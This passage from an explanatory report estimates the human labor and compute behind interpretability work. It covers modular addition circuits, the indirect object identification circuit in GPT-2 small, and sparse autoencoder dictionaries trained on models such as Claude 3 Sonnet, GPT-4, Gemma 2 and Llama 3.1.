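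The 2024 study tested the method on a different task, finding the largest of several numbers, with one-layer transformers that had no MLP layer. More detailed understanding produced shorter proofs, and the tightness of the bounds could be used to grade the explanations. The main obstacle was small errors with no pattern. An ablation measures how much such errors matter on average, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all add up. The researchers also failed to shorten one part of the proof substantially, and learned nothing qualitatively new about the networks. Checking every input for modular addition already takes very little compute, so a proof would save little and would mainly test the explanation.

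*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) tries to reconcile the competing accounts. It argues that Clock and Pizza are two ways of carrying out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after division by several others. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and the right answer is the number common to all the sets. In the example of 100 + 50, frequency 14 can barely distinguish 37 from 45 because it favours numbers about eight apart, so the other frequencies are needed to single out 37. The paper also reports this structure in neurons from a published Pizza network, which looked identical to simpler neurons after the researchers reordered the inputs.

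Two studies from 2026 examine why training produces these waves. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) follows two-layer networks from the start of training and describes how frequencies compete within each neuron. The winner depends on how strong each frequency is at the start and how well its phases, the positions of its peaks, line up. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that earlier theory had not fully explained why networks learn waves, since a network need not learn them just because they can solve the task. It derives the waves from statistics of the training data and extends the method to other tasks. Both studies use networks simpler than Nanda's transformer, so their results may not carry over to it completely.

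None of these follow-up studies gives a figure for labor. If the five that deal with modular addition or its extension to groups each took as much work as the ICLR paper, they would add 12.5 to 40 person-months, several times the labor of the original project. Some of that work would have gone into answering new questions rather than making corrections, but a first explanation may still represent only a small part of the eventual labor.

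### Why this case was cheap

Even so, the original project took only one to four hours per MLP neuron, compared with at least 100 hours for each curve detector. Most of the neurons perform the same computation at one of five frequencies, so a researcher who understands the group at one frequency understands nearly all the neurons.

The task also had a single right answer for every input, and the network solved it with a single circuit. Nanda didn't have to decide which behaviour to study or separate it from thousands of others. He told The Inside View that he chose grokking partly because its tiny models and clean tasks made it an unusually promising mystery for this kind of analysis. The team simplified the network further by leaving out components that complicate the mathematics. The network had so few parameters that a researcher could plot whole weight matrices and retrain it whenever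 a question came up.

Existing mathematics described the network closely. After noticing that the activations were periodic, the researchers used a Fourier transform to reduce large tables of numbers to a handful of waves, and textbook identities to guess how the network might combine them. Nanda still had to find the algorithm, but he could recognise it when he saw it and write down exactly what it predicted. No comparable theory specifies what a network should compute when it recognises a joke or a legal argument.

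The researchers could also measure each approximation on every possible input, so they did not have to worry that they had chosen the wrong examples. Researchers studying a language model must work from a sample, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens. Nanda and colleagues wrote that their analysis had still required "significant amounts of manual effort", and that larger models would probably need automated methods.

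## How much work did indirect object identification take?

Nanda's network could only do modular addition. GPT-2 small uses the same weights for grammar, facts, spelling and much else, so explaining one behaviour requires separating it from the rest. Wang, Variengien and colleagues attempted this for a simple piece of English in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). To their knowledge, it was the largest attempt at the time to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from start to finish.

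The team worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley. The task it studied, indirect object identification (IOI), is to supply the next word of a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object, but a plausible mistake is John, the subject, whose name appears twice.

The researchers generated prompts from 15 templates and a list of 100 first names. They scored the model by its logit difference, which in this example is Mary's logit minus John's. Across 100,000 prompts, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. But this score compares only the two names, and the model gave the right name an average probability of just 49%.

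A simple rule solves the task: find the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one left. The researchers picked IOI largely because such a rule exists, and later acknowledged that this probably made the task easier to explain than most of what the model does.

### The 26 heads

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. The circuit contains 26 of these 144 heads, which the team sorted into seven classes. Information passes through them in roughly this order:

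| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Note, at the word "went", that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Look back from the second "John" to the first and signal a repeat |
| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the same repeat by looking for the note at "went" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the prompt and steer the name movers away from the subject, John |
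| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise the score of that name |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower the score of that name |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Mostly take over the copying if the regular name movers are missing |

The S-inhibition heads steer the name movers mainly by passing on the position where John first appears, and less by passing on his name. To test this, the researchers made versions of each prompt that changed either the name or the position and kept the other, then patched the heads' outputs from those versions into the original run. Substituting a random name reduced the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Reversing the position signal, so that it pointed to Mary's place instead of John's, reduced the difference to −0.99, which means the model now favoured John.

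The team calculated what each name mover head would output if it attended entirely to a single name. That name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is good evidence that the heads copy names in general, not just in sentences where the answer is Mary.

The researchers were surprised to find backup heads. When they removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads started to do the copying. The team kept the eight with the largest effects that did not already belong to another class, using a 2% threshold that it called arbitrary. A different threshold would have changed the size of the circuit. The abstracts of the workshop and ICLR versions of *Interpretability in the Wild* both give a total of 28 heads, with no information on which heads are the extra two.

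### Testing one connection

The team worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. Ordinary patching can't isolate these direct effects, because changing one head also changes everything downstream, so the effect can reach the output by many routes. The team therefore introduced path patching, which measures the effect of a single connection.

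Suppose they want to know whether a particular S-inhibition head influences where a name mover looks. A head decides where to look by means of a query, a list of numbers that it computes from the residual stream. The test takes four forward passes:

1. Run the model on a prompt with the same wording but three unrelated names, and save every head's output.
2. Run it on the Mary and John prompt, and save those outputs too.
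3. Run the Mary and John prompt again, but give the S-inhibition head its output from the unrelated names and hold every other head at its saved Mary and John output. Record the query that the name mover would now compute.
4. Run the Mary and John prompt once more, replace only the name mover's query with the recorded one, and measure the logit difference.

If the difference falls, the connection carries information the model depends on. When the team did this for all four S-inhibition heads together, the name movers attended more to John.

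The researchers averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts. Testing every head's effect on one target therefore takes about:

144 heads × 200 pairs × 4 passes = 115,200 passes

GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters. At 2 FLOP per parameter and 20 tokens per prompt, that makes:

115,200 × 20 × 2 × (1.24 × 10⁸) ≈ 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP

One sweep takes about as much compute as training the modular addition network once, or about a minute on a graphics card that sustains 10¹³ FLOP per second. The published analysis involves roughly eight sweeps. If the team had repeated all of them a thousand times while fixing mistakes, the total would still be less than a millionth of the reference model's training compute.

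Even a brute-force search would have taken little compute. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. The earlier head can affect the later one's query, its keys (which determine what it finds at each word) or its values (which determine what it copies), so there are 28,512 connections to test. Testing them all would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP, or three hours on the same card. But this would only produce a number for each connection, and someone would still have to work out what the important ones carry.

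Much of the difficulty lay in designing experiments that measured the right thing. To remove a head, the team replaced its output with its average output over many sentences. In earlier versions of the work, these were IOI sentences, so the average no longer identified the repeated name but still carried the information that some name had been repeated. As a result, removing the duplicate-token and induction heads seemed to make little difference. More computation would not have corrected this error. The researchers fixed it by averaging over sentences with three different names.

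### Three tests of the circuit

The team checked its circuit against three criteria, the first of which was faithfulness. When the researchers removed all the other heads, the circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, which is usually reported as 87% of the model's performance.

A circuit is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the task. To test this, the researchers removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and compared the results. If the model performs much better than the circuit after the removal, it must have other heads that do the same job. The gaps were small when the researchers removed heads at random or a whole class at a time. But when they searched for the combinations that produced the largest gaps, adding one head at a time, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire score. These combinations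 mixed heads from several classes, so the researchers could learn little from them about what was missing.

An exhaustive completeness test is one of the few parts of this project where compute would have been an obstacle. The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, and each additional head would double that number. Testing every subset on 200 prompts, running the circuit and the model once each per prompt, would take around 10²⁰ FLOP, or five months on the same graphics card.

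A circuit is minimal if it contains no heads it doesn't need. To test this, the team looked for a set of other heads whose removal would reveal each head's contribution. Every head changed the score by at least 1% of the full model's logit difference. Some barely passed, including two of the backup heads, which changed the score by only 0.04.

The team also built a simpler circuit from 13 heads, leaving out the negative and backup heads and a few others with less distinct roles. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, so if the researchers had tested only faithfulness, they could have stopped at half the circuit. The larger circuit did much better when they removed random heads or whole classes of heads, but it failed the hardest completeness test about as badly as the simpler one.

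### How many person-months?

Wang and colleagues don't state how long the project took, though they mention skipping some checks "due to time constraints". In Shlegeris and Greenblatt's *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (2026), Buck Shlegeris, one of the paper's authors, credits Wang with the idea and recalls urging the team to find the biggest circuit ever, but he doesn't give a duration either. The researchers gave a time for only one small task. One of them spent an hour thinking about how to fool the model before finding prompts that did.

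Variengien lists an internship at Redwood from August 2022 to February 2023, and the paper appeared in November 2022, which leaves about three months for Variengien's work on it. The writing was probably under way by 15 September, because the bibliography includes an essay that the team consulted on that date. Kevin Wang and Arthur Conmy, the other two main researchers, may have started earlier. Conmy gives only the years 2022 and 2023 for his time at Redwood.

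The remaining two authors probably spent less time on the project. Bau Lab's *Circuit Discovery* lists Shlegeris as Redwood's chief technology officer and Jacob Steinhardt as an assistant professor at Berkeley. On these assumptions:

low estimate: 3 months × 3 people × 50% of their time + 2 senior authors × 0.25 months = 5 person-months

high estimate: 6 months × 2 people × 100% of their time + 3 months for Variengien + 2 senior authors × 1 month = 17 person-months

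The shares of time, the six months and the senior authors' contributions are all guesses. If the three main researchers worked full time from August to October, they spent 9 person-months, which is probably closer to the truth than either end of the range.

The estimate excludes the revision for ICLR, whose programme chairs asked for a more critical discussion of the limitations. It also excludes earlier work by others. Wang's team built its code on Nanda's EasyTransformer library, and other researchers had already discovered induction heads. The team recognised these heads by their attention pattern and confirmed the match with an existing test, which must have been much quicker than discovering them.

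The estimate works out to between 31 and 105 hours per head. A head is much larger than a neuron, though. Each head in GPT-2 small has about 197,000 weights, nearly as many as the whole modular addition network. The team also studied some heads more closely than others. It ran several experiments on the name movers but says it did not thoroughly investigate the backup heads, which make up almost a third of the circuit.

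Later papers describe this kind of work in similar terms but don't measure it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) says that circuit analysis has typically taken "substantial time and the involvement of multiple researchers". *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites IOI among the successes of the manual approach, but calls the approach labor-intensive and dependent on subjective choices about what to test. It adds that researchers publish the final interpretation but rarely the repeated guessing and checking that led to it. The false start with averages is an example of work that usually goes unrecorded. Automated methods have since recovered parts of the circuit. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* reports a search that found nine heads, all among the 26.

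### What later checks found

The 87% figure depends on how researchers run the test. When the same automated-discovery study rebuilt the circuit as 1,041 exact connections, the circuit scored 3.24, or 79% of the full model's 4.11. The full model scored 3.56 in the original study, so the two studies probably used different prompts as well as different definitions of the circuit.

Redwood soon became more sceptical. By late 2022 its researchers had developed causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces activations throughout a model with ones that should make no difference if the explanation is right. Variengien applied it to the IOI circuit, leaving the MLP layers in place because the paper had not studied them. Shlegeris recalls that when Redwood scored various published explanations this way, the numbers were "pretty unimpressive". He doesn't say how the IOI circuit scored, so his remark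 is better evidence about the standards of the time than about this circuit.

The negative name movers show how much work can remain after a head has been labeled. Wang and colleagues could only speculate that these heads hedge the model's prediction to limit the loss when it is wrong. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) then devoted a whole paper, *Copy Suppression*, to one of the two heads. They found that it lowers the score of a word that the model is already likely to copy from earlier in the text. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024), such heads are important for calibrating the model's confidence, and many circuits contain them. The IOI team had described the head's effect correctly and found a similar effect on repeated sequences of random tokens, which suggested that its role was not limited to IOI. Understanding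 what it does in ordinary text still took the *Copy Suppression* project, which had five authors, three of them joint first authors.

Other doubts concern the simple rule the circuit is supposed to carry out. Wang and colleagues used the rule to design prompts that should confuse the model, by adding a sentence that repeats Mary's name. The model then preferred John 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence repeating John's name had no such effect, so the result supports the claim that the model detects repeated names. But *GPT-2′s IOI behavior is defined where the paper's algorithm isn't*, an undated forum post, objects that when both names are repeated, the rule discards both and gives no answer, while the model still gets it right about 77% of the time.

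The model might succeed on such prompts by using the same heads in the same way, the same heads differently, or other heads. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) raise these possibilities for the IOI circuit in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, and note that researchers usually discover circuits with one narrow prompt format. Wang's team suspected that the circuit differed slightly even among the templates they used. The problem also appears in Qwen2.5-7B, a much larger model than GPT-2 small. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit found in that model with one word order scored 0.96 on that order but 0.67 on sentences with three people.

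The team listed many open questions. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, which Nanda recorded with the three main researchers, these include how the heads encode position and why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. For lack of time, the team also skipped checks that would have traced the behaviour of the duplicate-token and induction heads to their weights. The explanation is therefore less complete than the one for curve detectors, whose weights a person could write by hand.

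The biggest omission is the MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of the model's parameters outside its vocabulary tables. Removing any one of them after the first did little damage, but removing all of them except the first brought the logit difference down to −1.1, so the model favoured the wrong name. The months of work gave a convincing account of how information about names moves between words in one kind of sentence, but did not explain what the MLP layers do to that information.

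## What has it cost to train dictionaries on frontier models?

The analyses of curve detectors, modular addition and IOI took months of human work and very little compute, but training an SAE on a frontier model is a serious engineering project. Anthropic and OpenAI did it in 2024 with Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. Neither company published its model's size, so we have to estimate the cost from a formula and check it against open models.

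### The cost of one dictionary

Let x be the list of D activations that an SAE reads at one place in a model, and F the number of features in its dictionary. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Claude 3 Sonnet, feature i has the value

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

where wᵢ is a list of D weights, bᵢ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. With dᵢ for the feature's direction, another list of D weights, and c for a second offset, the reconstruction is

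x̂ = c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + f_F(x)d_F

Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × (f₁(x)|d₁| + … + f_F(x)|d_F|)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on active features, and λ sets how much it counts.

The SAE therefore has D weights per feature in each layer, or 2 × F × D in total. At 6 FLOP per weight per token, that gives

SAE training compute ≈ 12 × features × width × tokens

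The model also has to process the text to produce the activations, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, makes a convenient example. It has 8 billion parameters and a width of 4,096, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. Suppose a team trains an SAE with 131,072 features at one layer, on 8 billion tokens:

| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
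| Train the SAE | 12 × 131,072 × 4,096 × (8 × 10⁹) | 5.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| Run Llama on the text | 2 × (8 × 10⁹) × (8 × 10⁹) | 1.3 × 10²⁰ |
| Train Llama itself | 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) | 7.2 × 10²³ |

The first two steps together take about 1/4,000 of the compute that went into Llama. Running the model takes more than twice as much compute as training the SAE, although a team can avoid part of that by stopping each pass at the layer it is studying. The two use equal compute at about 325,000 features, or at 2 million for the reference model, which is larger and wider.

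### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. They chose the residual stream partly because it is smaller than the MLP layer, so the SAE takes less compute. They chose the middle of the model because they expected to find abstract features there. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were dead.

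Anthropic kept the model's size confidential and left the units off some of its plots, so nobody outside the company can calculate what the runs cost. But the formula implies that training a 34-million-feature SAE on the reference model would take 4 × 10¹² FLOP per token, about 17 times as much as the model itself uses to process the token.

In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's largest SAE, which had 16 million features, on 40 billion tokens of activations from a layer five sixths of the way through GPT-4. They replaced the penalty on active features with TopK, which keeps the k largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero. This let them choose the number of active features directly, without searching for a suitable λ.

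GPT-4's size is also secret, but a run of the same dimensions on the reference model would take:

SAE: 12 × (1.6 × 10⁷) × 10,000 × (4 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 8 × 10²² FLOP

forward passes: (2.4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 1 × 10²² FLOP

That is a little over 1% of the reference model's training compute, for one dictionary at one layer.

OpenAI probably used less compute than the formula suggests, because the formula counts multiplications by every weight, even when the feature's value is zero. Each training step involves six large matrix multiplications, one forward and two backward for each of the SAE's two layers. Only the first has to cover the whole dictionary, since the active features can't be identified until all the features have been computed. Gao and colleagues wrote GPU code that skips most of the work in the other five. In theory this cuts the compute by up to a factor of six, which would bring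 the run on the reference model down to about 0.3% of the compute used to train that model.

The resulting dictionary was far from a complete substitute for GPT-4's activations. When the researchers replaced them with the SAE's reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. A more common measure, which compares the damage with the damage from deleting the activations, gave a score of 98.2%. Gao and colleagues consider this measure misleading because deleting the residual stream does so much harm that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

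### What more compute buys

Both teams used scaling laws, which are curves fitted to many small runs, to plan their large ones. Gao and colleagues measured reconstruction error as a fraction of the error from always guessing the average activation. For the best SAE at each compute budget, they found

error = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

where C is the compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining. At a billionth of GPT-4's compute the formula gives an error of 0.41, and at a hundred-thousandth it gives 0.24. So ten thousand times as much compute reduces the error by about 40%. Even if C were 1, meaning that the SAE took as much compute as GPT-4, the predicted error would be 0.15, though this is far outside the range the team tested.

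The 0.09 is a floor that no amount of compute removes, at least with this type of SAE. Gao and colleagues did not expect a floor, since a large enough SAE can in principle reproduce anything. They suspect that part of the activations is noise with no structure to learn, but they say they don't fully understand the floor.

Templeton and colleagues also found that loss fell roughly as a power law in compute. For activations of a given width, compute is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so a larger dictionary allows fewer steps on the same budget. The best values of both grew as power laws in compute, with features growing somewhat faster. If the budget rose a hundredfold, the best dictionary would have a little more than ten times as many features and train for a little less than ten times as many steps. The team used this analysis to choose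 the number of steps for the 34-million-feature run.

Gao and colleagues doubt that SAE training should aim for the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. People use language models for their predictions, so it makes sense to stop training at the point that gives the best predictions for the compute used. But researchers train an SAE for its features, and a larger dictionary can reconstruct activations more accurately without its individual features being any better. Templeton and colleagues accept that their loss is an imperfect proxy for quality, but found that dictionaries with low loss tended to have interpretable features.

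The alternative is to train until the SAE stops improving. On GPT-4, the number of tokens this took grew as the number of features to the power 0.65. Compute is proportional to tokens times features, so it grows as the number of features to the power 1.65, and training ten times as many features requires about 45 times as much compute. Gao and colleagues expect the token requirement to start rising faster at some point, because otherwise each feature would eventually have almost no examples to learn from. They did not have enough compute to train their 16-million-feature SAE until it stopped improving.

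### The people behind the runs

The Claude 3 Sonnet paper appeared on 21 May 2024. Templeton and colleagues write that scaling SAEs had been a major priority for Anthropic's interpretability team in the eight months since its previous paper, which had applied the method to a one-layer transformer. The paper has 26 authors, two of them marked as core contributors:

low estimate: 8 months × 2 people × 50% of their time + 24 other authors × 0.5 months = 20 person-months

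high estimate: 8 months × 2 people × 100% of their time + 24 other authors × 3 months = 88 person-months

The eight months and the author counts come from the paper, but the shares of time are assumptions. The core contributors account for 8 to 16 person-months, so most of the uncertainty concerns the other 24 authors. Half a month each may be too little for a project that was a priority for the whole team, while three months each would be more than a third of the period. The estimate covers the study of the features as well as the training runs, but not the earlier one-layer project or the systems Anthropic had already built to run Claude.

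The largest dictionary had about 12 million live features, so the labor works out to between one and four seconds per feature, compared with at least 100 hours for a curve detector. The comparison mostly shows how little anyone knows about a typical feature, since nobody looked at the great majority of the features.

OpenAI's paper has nine authors and a detailed statement of who did what. Leo Gao, the primary contributor, wrote the training code and the basic infrastructure for the GPT-4 experiments. He worked on the GPU code and on splitting the computation across machines, and ran most of the scaling experiments. Three core research contributors compared SAE designs, collected activations, tested explanations and built a website for viewing features. Gabriel Goh, who had worked on the curve circuits, suggested TopK. The statement also credits a colleague named Cathy, who isn't on the author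 list, with helping to find safety-relevant features, so an author list can leave out some of the people who did the work.

Much of Gao's systems work was necessary because SAEs are hard to split across chips. A large language model has many layers, which engineers can place on different chips, but an SAE has only two, both enormous. The team had to split each layer of the largest SAE into 512 parts, and the chips then had to compare results on every batch to find the k largest values. Gao and colleagues estimate that a straightforward implementation could have been ten times slower at this scale.

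### Dictionaries at every layer

A dictionary at one layer can show what the model represents there, but tracing a circuit through the model takes dictionaries at many layers. Google DeepMind trained these for smaller models. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and three layers of the 27B model. In the two smaller models, the team trained SAEs on each layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream. The release contains more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total, many of which probably overlap. Most SAEs have between 16,000 and 131,000 features, and a few have a million. The team trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens.

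Lieberum and colleagues say that the project used over 20% of the training compute of GPT-3. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so 20% is about 6.3 × 10²² FLOP. We can check the SAE formula against this figure. For one version of every dictionary in the release, the formula gives about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. The team trained roughly five versions of each, with different numbers of active features, which brings the total to about 6 × 10²² FLOP. The calculation is rough, so the close match is probably partly luck, but it suggests that the formula is about right for large dense SAEs.

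Gemma Scope used around 14% as much compute as it took to train the models it covers. Google trained the 2B model on 2 trillion tokens and the 9B model on 8 trillion, which took about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP in total. A single dictionary takes a tiny share of a model's training compute, but the total is large because Gemma Scope includes hundreds of dictionaries in several versions.

Storage was a bigger problem than compute time. Lieberum and colleagues report that a 131,000-feature SAE took 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 tokens on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about a day. But storing 8 billion activations from one place in the 9B model took about 100 tebibytes, and the whole project stored about 20 pebibytes (22 million gigabytes).

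The team stored all these activations because it calculated that keeping them on disk for 10 to 100 days is usually at least ten times cheaper than running the model on the text again. Storing them also let the team retrain an SAE with different settings at any time. But training a single SAE on the 9B model at full speed requires reading more than a gibibyte per second from disk, so the team built a system of servers that read the data once and passed it to several training runs.

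Academic groups rarely have that much storage. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B without storing the activations in advance. They trained two dictionary sizes (about 32,000 and 131,000 features) at four places in each of the model's 32 layers. A token of text takes 2 bytes, but its activations at one place take about 8,000, so the researchers stored the text and generated activations as needed. These went into a buffer that they refilled and shuffled whenever half of it had been used. A single A100 graphics card is enough to train an SAE on the 8B model this way.

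The drawback is that the model must reprocess the same text for each new dictionary. If every SAE in a suite of this shape used 8 billion tokens, training them all would take about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 1% of Llama's training compute. Running the whole model again for each SAE would take about 3 × 10²² FLOP, four times as much. Stopping each run at the relevant layer, or training several SAEs from the same buffer, would reduce the compute spent running the model.

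Google DeepMind followed up in 2025 with Gemma Scope 2, for the newer Gemma 3 models. Its technical paper has six authors, five of whom had also worked on the first Gemma Scope.

Researchers have also moved on to much larger open models. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained SAEs in 2025 on DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion per token. The model has a width of 7,168, and DeepSeek trained the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens. An SAE with a million features, trained on 8 billion tokens, would take:

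SAE: 12 × 1,048,576 × 7,168 × (8 × 10⁹) ≈ 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

forward passes: 2 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (8 × 10⁹) ≈ 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP

This is about 0.04% of the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train the base model. Memory is a bigger obstacle for a small team. It has to load all 671 billion parameters even though each token uses few of them, and at one byte each they don't fit on eight 80-gigabyte graphics cards.

### Replaying activations

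The 2024 projects trained on billions of activations from each place they studied. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, listed for the machine learning conference ICML, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) asked how many of those activations need to be distinct. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with four dictionary sizes and three training budgets. For each combination, they kept the total number of activations the same but varied how many were distinct, from a large set used once to a small set used 128 times.

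Very small sets of distinct activations gave poor results, but quality soon levelled off as the sets grew. When training used 1.28 billion activations in total, the smallest dictionary, with about 16,000 features, came within half a percentage point of the best explained variance with 20 million distinct activations, each used 64 times. That cut storage from 9.5 tebibytes to 153 gibibytes. The largest dictionary, with 128,000 features, needed 160 million distinct activations to meet the same limit, cutting storage eightfold. A stricter limit would sometimes double the storage needed.

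Replay has a limit because an SAE can't learn a feature that never appears in its data. If a feature occurs with probability p and activations are independent, its chance of being missing from U activations is (1 − p)^U. A feature that occurs once in 100 million tokens has an 82% chance of being missing from 20 million activations and a 20% chance of being missing from 160 million. Real activations aren't independent, since many come from the same documents, so Koriagin and colleagues treat this calculation as an explanation of the pattern and not as a guarantee.

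Compute falls by less than storage does, because the SAE still trains on the full number of activations and only the forward passes become rarer. Compared with generating fresh activations throughout, and assuming each forward pass runs through the whole of Llama, the 64-fold replay reduces total compute by a factor of about 16 and the eightfold replay by a factor of 2.7. These figures come from counting FLOP. Koriagin and colleagues did not time their runs from start to finish, and they trained only one SAE for each setting, so random variation between runs is unknown.

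Replay may save less storage at frontier scale. At the largest training budget, the number of distinct activations needed roughly doubled each time the dictionary size doubled. OpenAI's 16-million-feature SAE was about 128 times larger than the largest dictionary in the study. If the trend continued, an SAE of that size would need between 20 and 41 billion distinct activations. OpenAI used 40 billion in total, so replay would have halved its storage at best. This extrapolates well beyond the data, but it suggests that the 64-fold saving applies mainly to small dictionaries with long training runs.

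### Using fewer bits

Lower numerical precision makes each operation faster and reduces the memory needed, but doesn't change the number of operations. Goodfire's *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?* compared eleven ways of storing and multiplying the numbers in an SAE. The main comparison used 72 SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on single layers of two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-3B.

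Storing the weights in 16 bits instead of 32 had no measurable effect on quality. The optimizer was more sensitive to lower precision. Adam, the usual training algorithm, keeps running averages for every weight, and these take up more memory than the weights. With 8-bit averages and 16-bit weights, an SAE with 262,144 features needed 22 gibibytes of memory instead of 50 and trained 1.4 times as fast. Smaller SAEs trained this way did just as well on a standard benchmark of 113 classification tasks.

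That benchmark did not reveal a serious fault in the 8-bit SAEs. On tokens at the start of a text, where Gemma's activations are unusually large, their reconstruction error was 23 times that of the full-precision SAEs. The researchers had left these tokens out of training to see how the SAEs would handle unfamiliar input. Stochastic rounding, which rounds a number up or down at random so that small updates are preserved on average, reduced the error to about twice that of full precision and slowed training by less than 2%.

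With 8-bit averages and a method that recalculates some intermediate results instead of storing them, an SAE with a million features could train on a single H100 graphics card that also held Gemma 2 2B. Each batch of 4,096 tokens took 0.78 seconds. At that rate, the 16 billion tokens that Gemma Scope used for dictionaries of this size would take about 35 days. However, the test ran for only 200 batches, and chanind-goodfire measured quality only up to 524,288 features, so the quality of a million-feature dictionary trained this way is untested.

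## What would it cost to find every feature?

Even the 34-million-feature dictionary left out much of what Claude 3 Sonnet represents. Templeton and colleagues thought they were quite likely orders of magnitude short of all the features. They said finding every feature in every layer would take "much more compute than the total compute needed to train the underlying models". They didn't publish a calculation, and they had no estimate of how many features there are.

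Checking the claim takes a few assumptions about how many features a layer contains and how much text an SAE needs to learn them. The best starting point is a pattern the team found in its own dictionaries.

### Rare concepts need large dictionaries

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. But Templeton and colleagues searched their largest dictionary and found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

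"Scaling Monosemanticity" tested which concepts get a feature of their own, using 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. The researchers ran text naming each concept through the model, noted the five most active features and had Sonnet describe what activates each one. A person then judged whether any description was specific to that concept.

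The dictionaries usually had features for common concepts but not for rare ones. A dictionary with N live features (those that aren't dead) had an even chance of having one for a concept that appeared slightly less than once in N tokens of training text. For the largest dictionary, with about 12 million live features, that was roughly one appearance in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live features to have an even chance of having one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

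The rule fits all three of the team's SAEs, but a billion live features is about 85 times as many as the largest of them had. Each concept could also be named with a single word, so the rule may not hold for abstract features such as deception. And a dictionary can represent a concept without giving it its own feature. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City.

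### Dead features

The rule counts live features, but a team pays to train the whole dictionary. The dead shares that Templeton and colleagues reported give the following totals:

| Dictionary size | Dead | Live features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

The dictionary grew 32-fold, while the number of live features grew about 11-fold. If that trend continued, a billion live features would require a dictionary of about 19 billion features. Three runs are a weak basis for extrapolation, and the team expected better training methods to reduce the number of dead features.

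Some of the dead features may just be rare. The team counted a feature as dead if it never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. A real feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens has a 1% chance of activating in that sample. With a billion features, researchers would need a much larger sample to tell dead features from rare ones.

### The compute for a billion features per layer

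Suppose a team trains one SAE on the residual stream at every layer of a model. Using the formulas for SAE training and pretraining (the training of the model itself), the two totals are:

SAEs: 12 × features × width × SAE tokens × layers

pretraining: 6 × (12 × layers × width²) × pretraining tokens

Dividing the first by the second cancels the number of layers and one factor of width:

SAE compute / pretraining compute ≈ features × SAE tokens / (6 × width × pretraining tokens)

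For the reference model, with a billion features per layer and 100 billion SAE tokens, the ratio is:

(10⁹ × 10¹¹) / (6 × 10⁴ × 10¹³) ≈ 170

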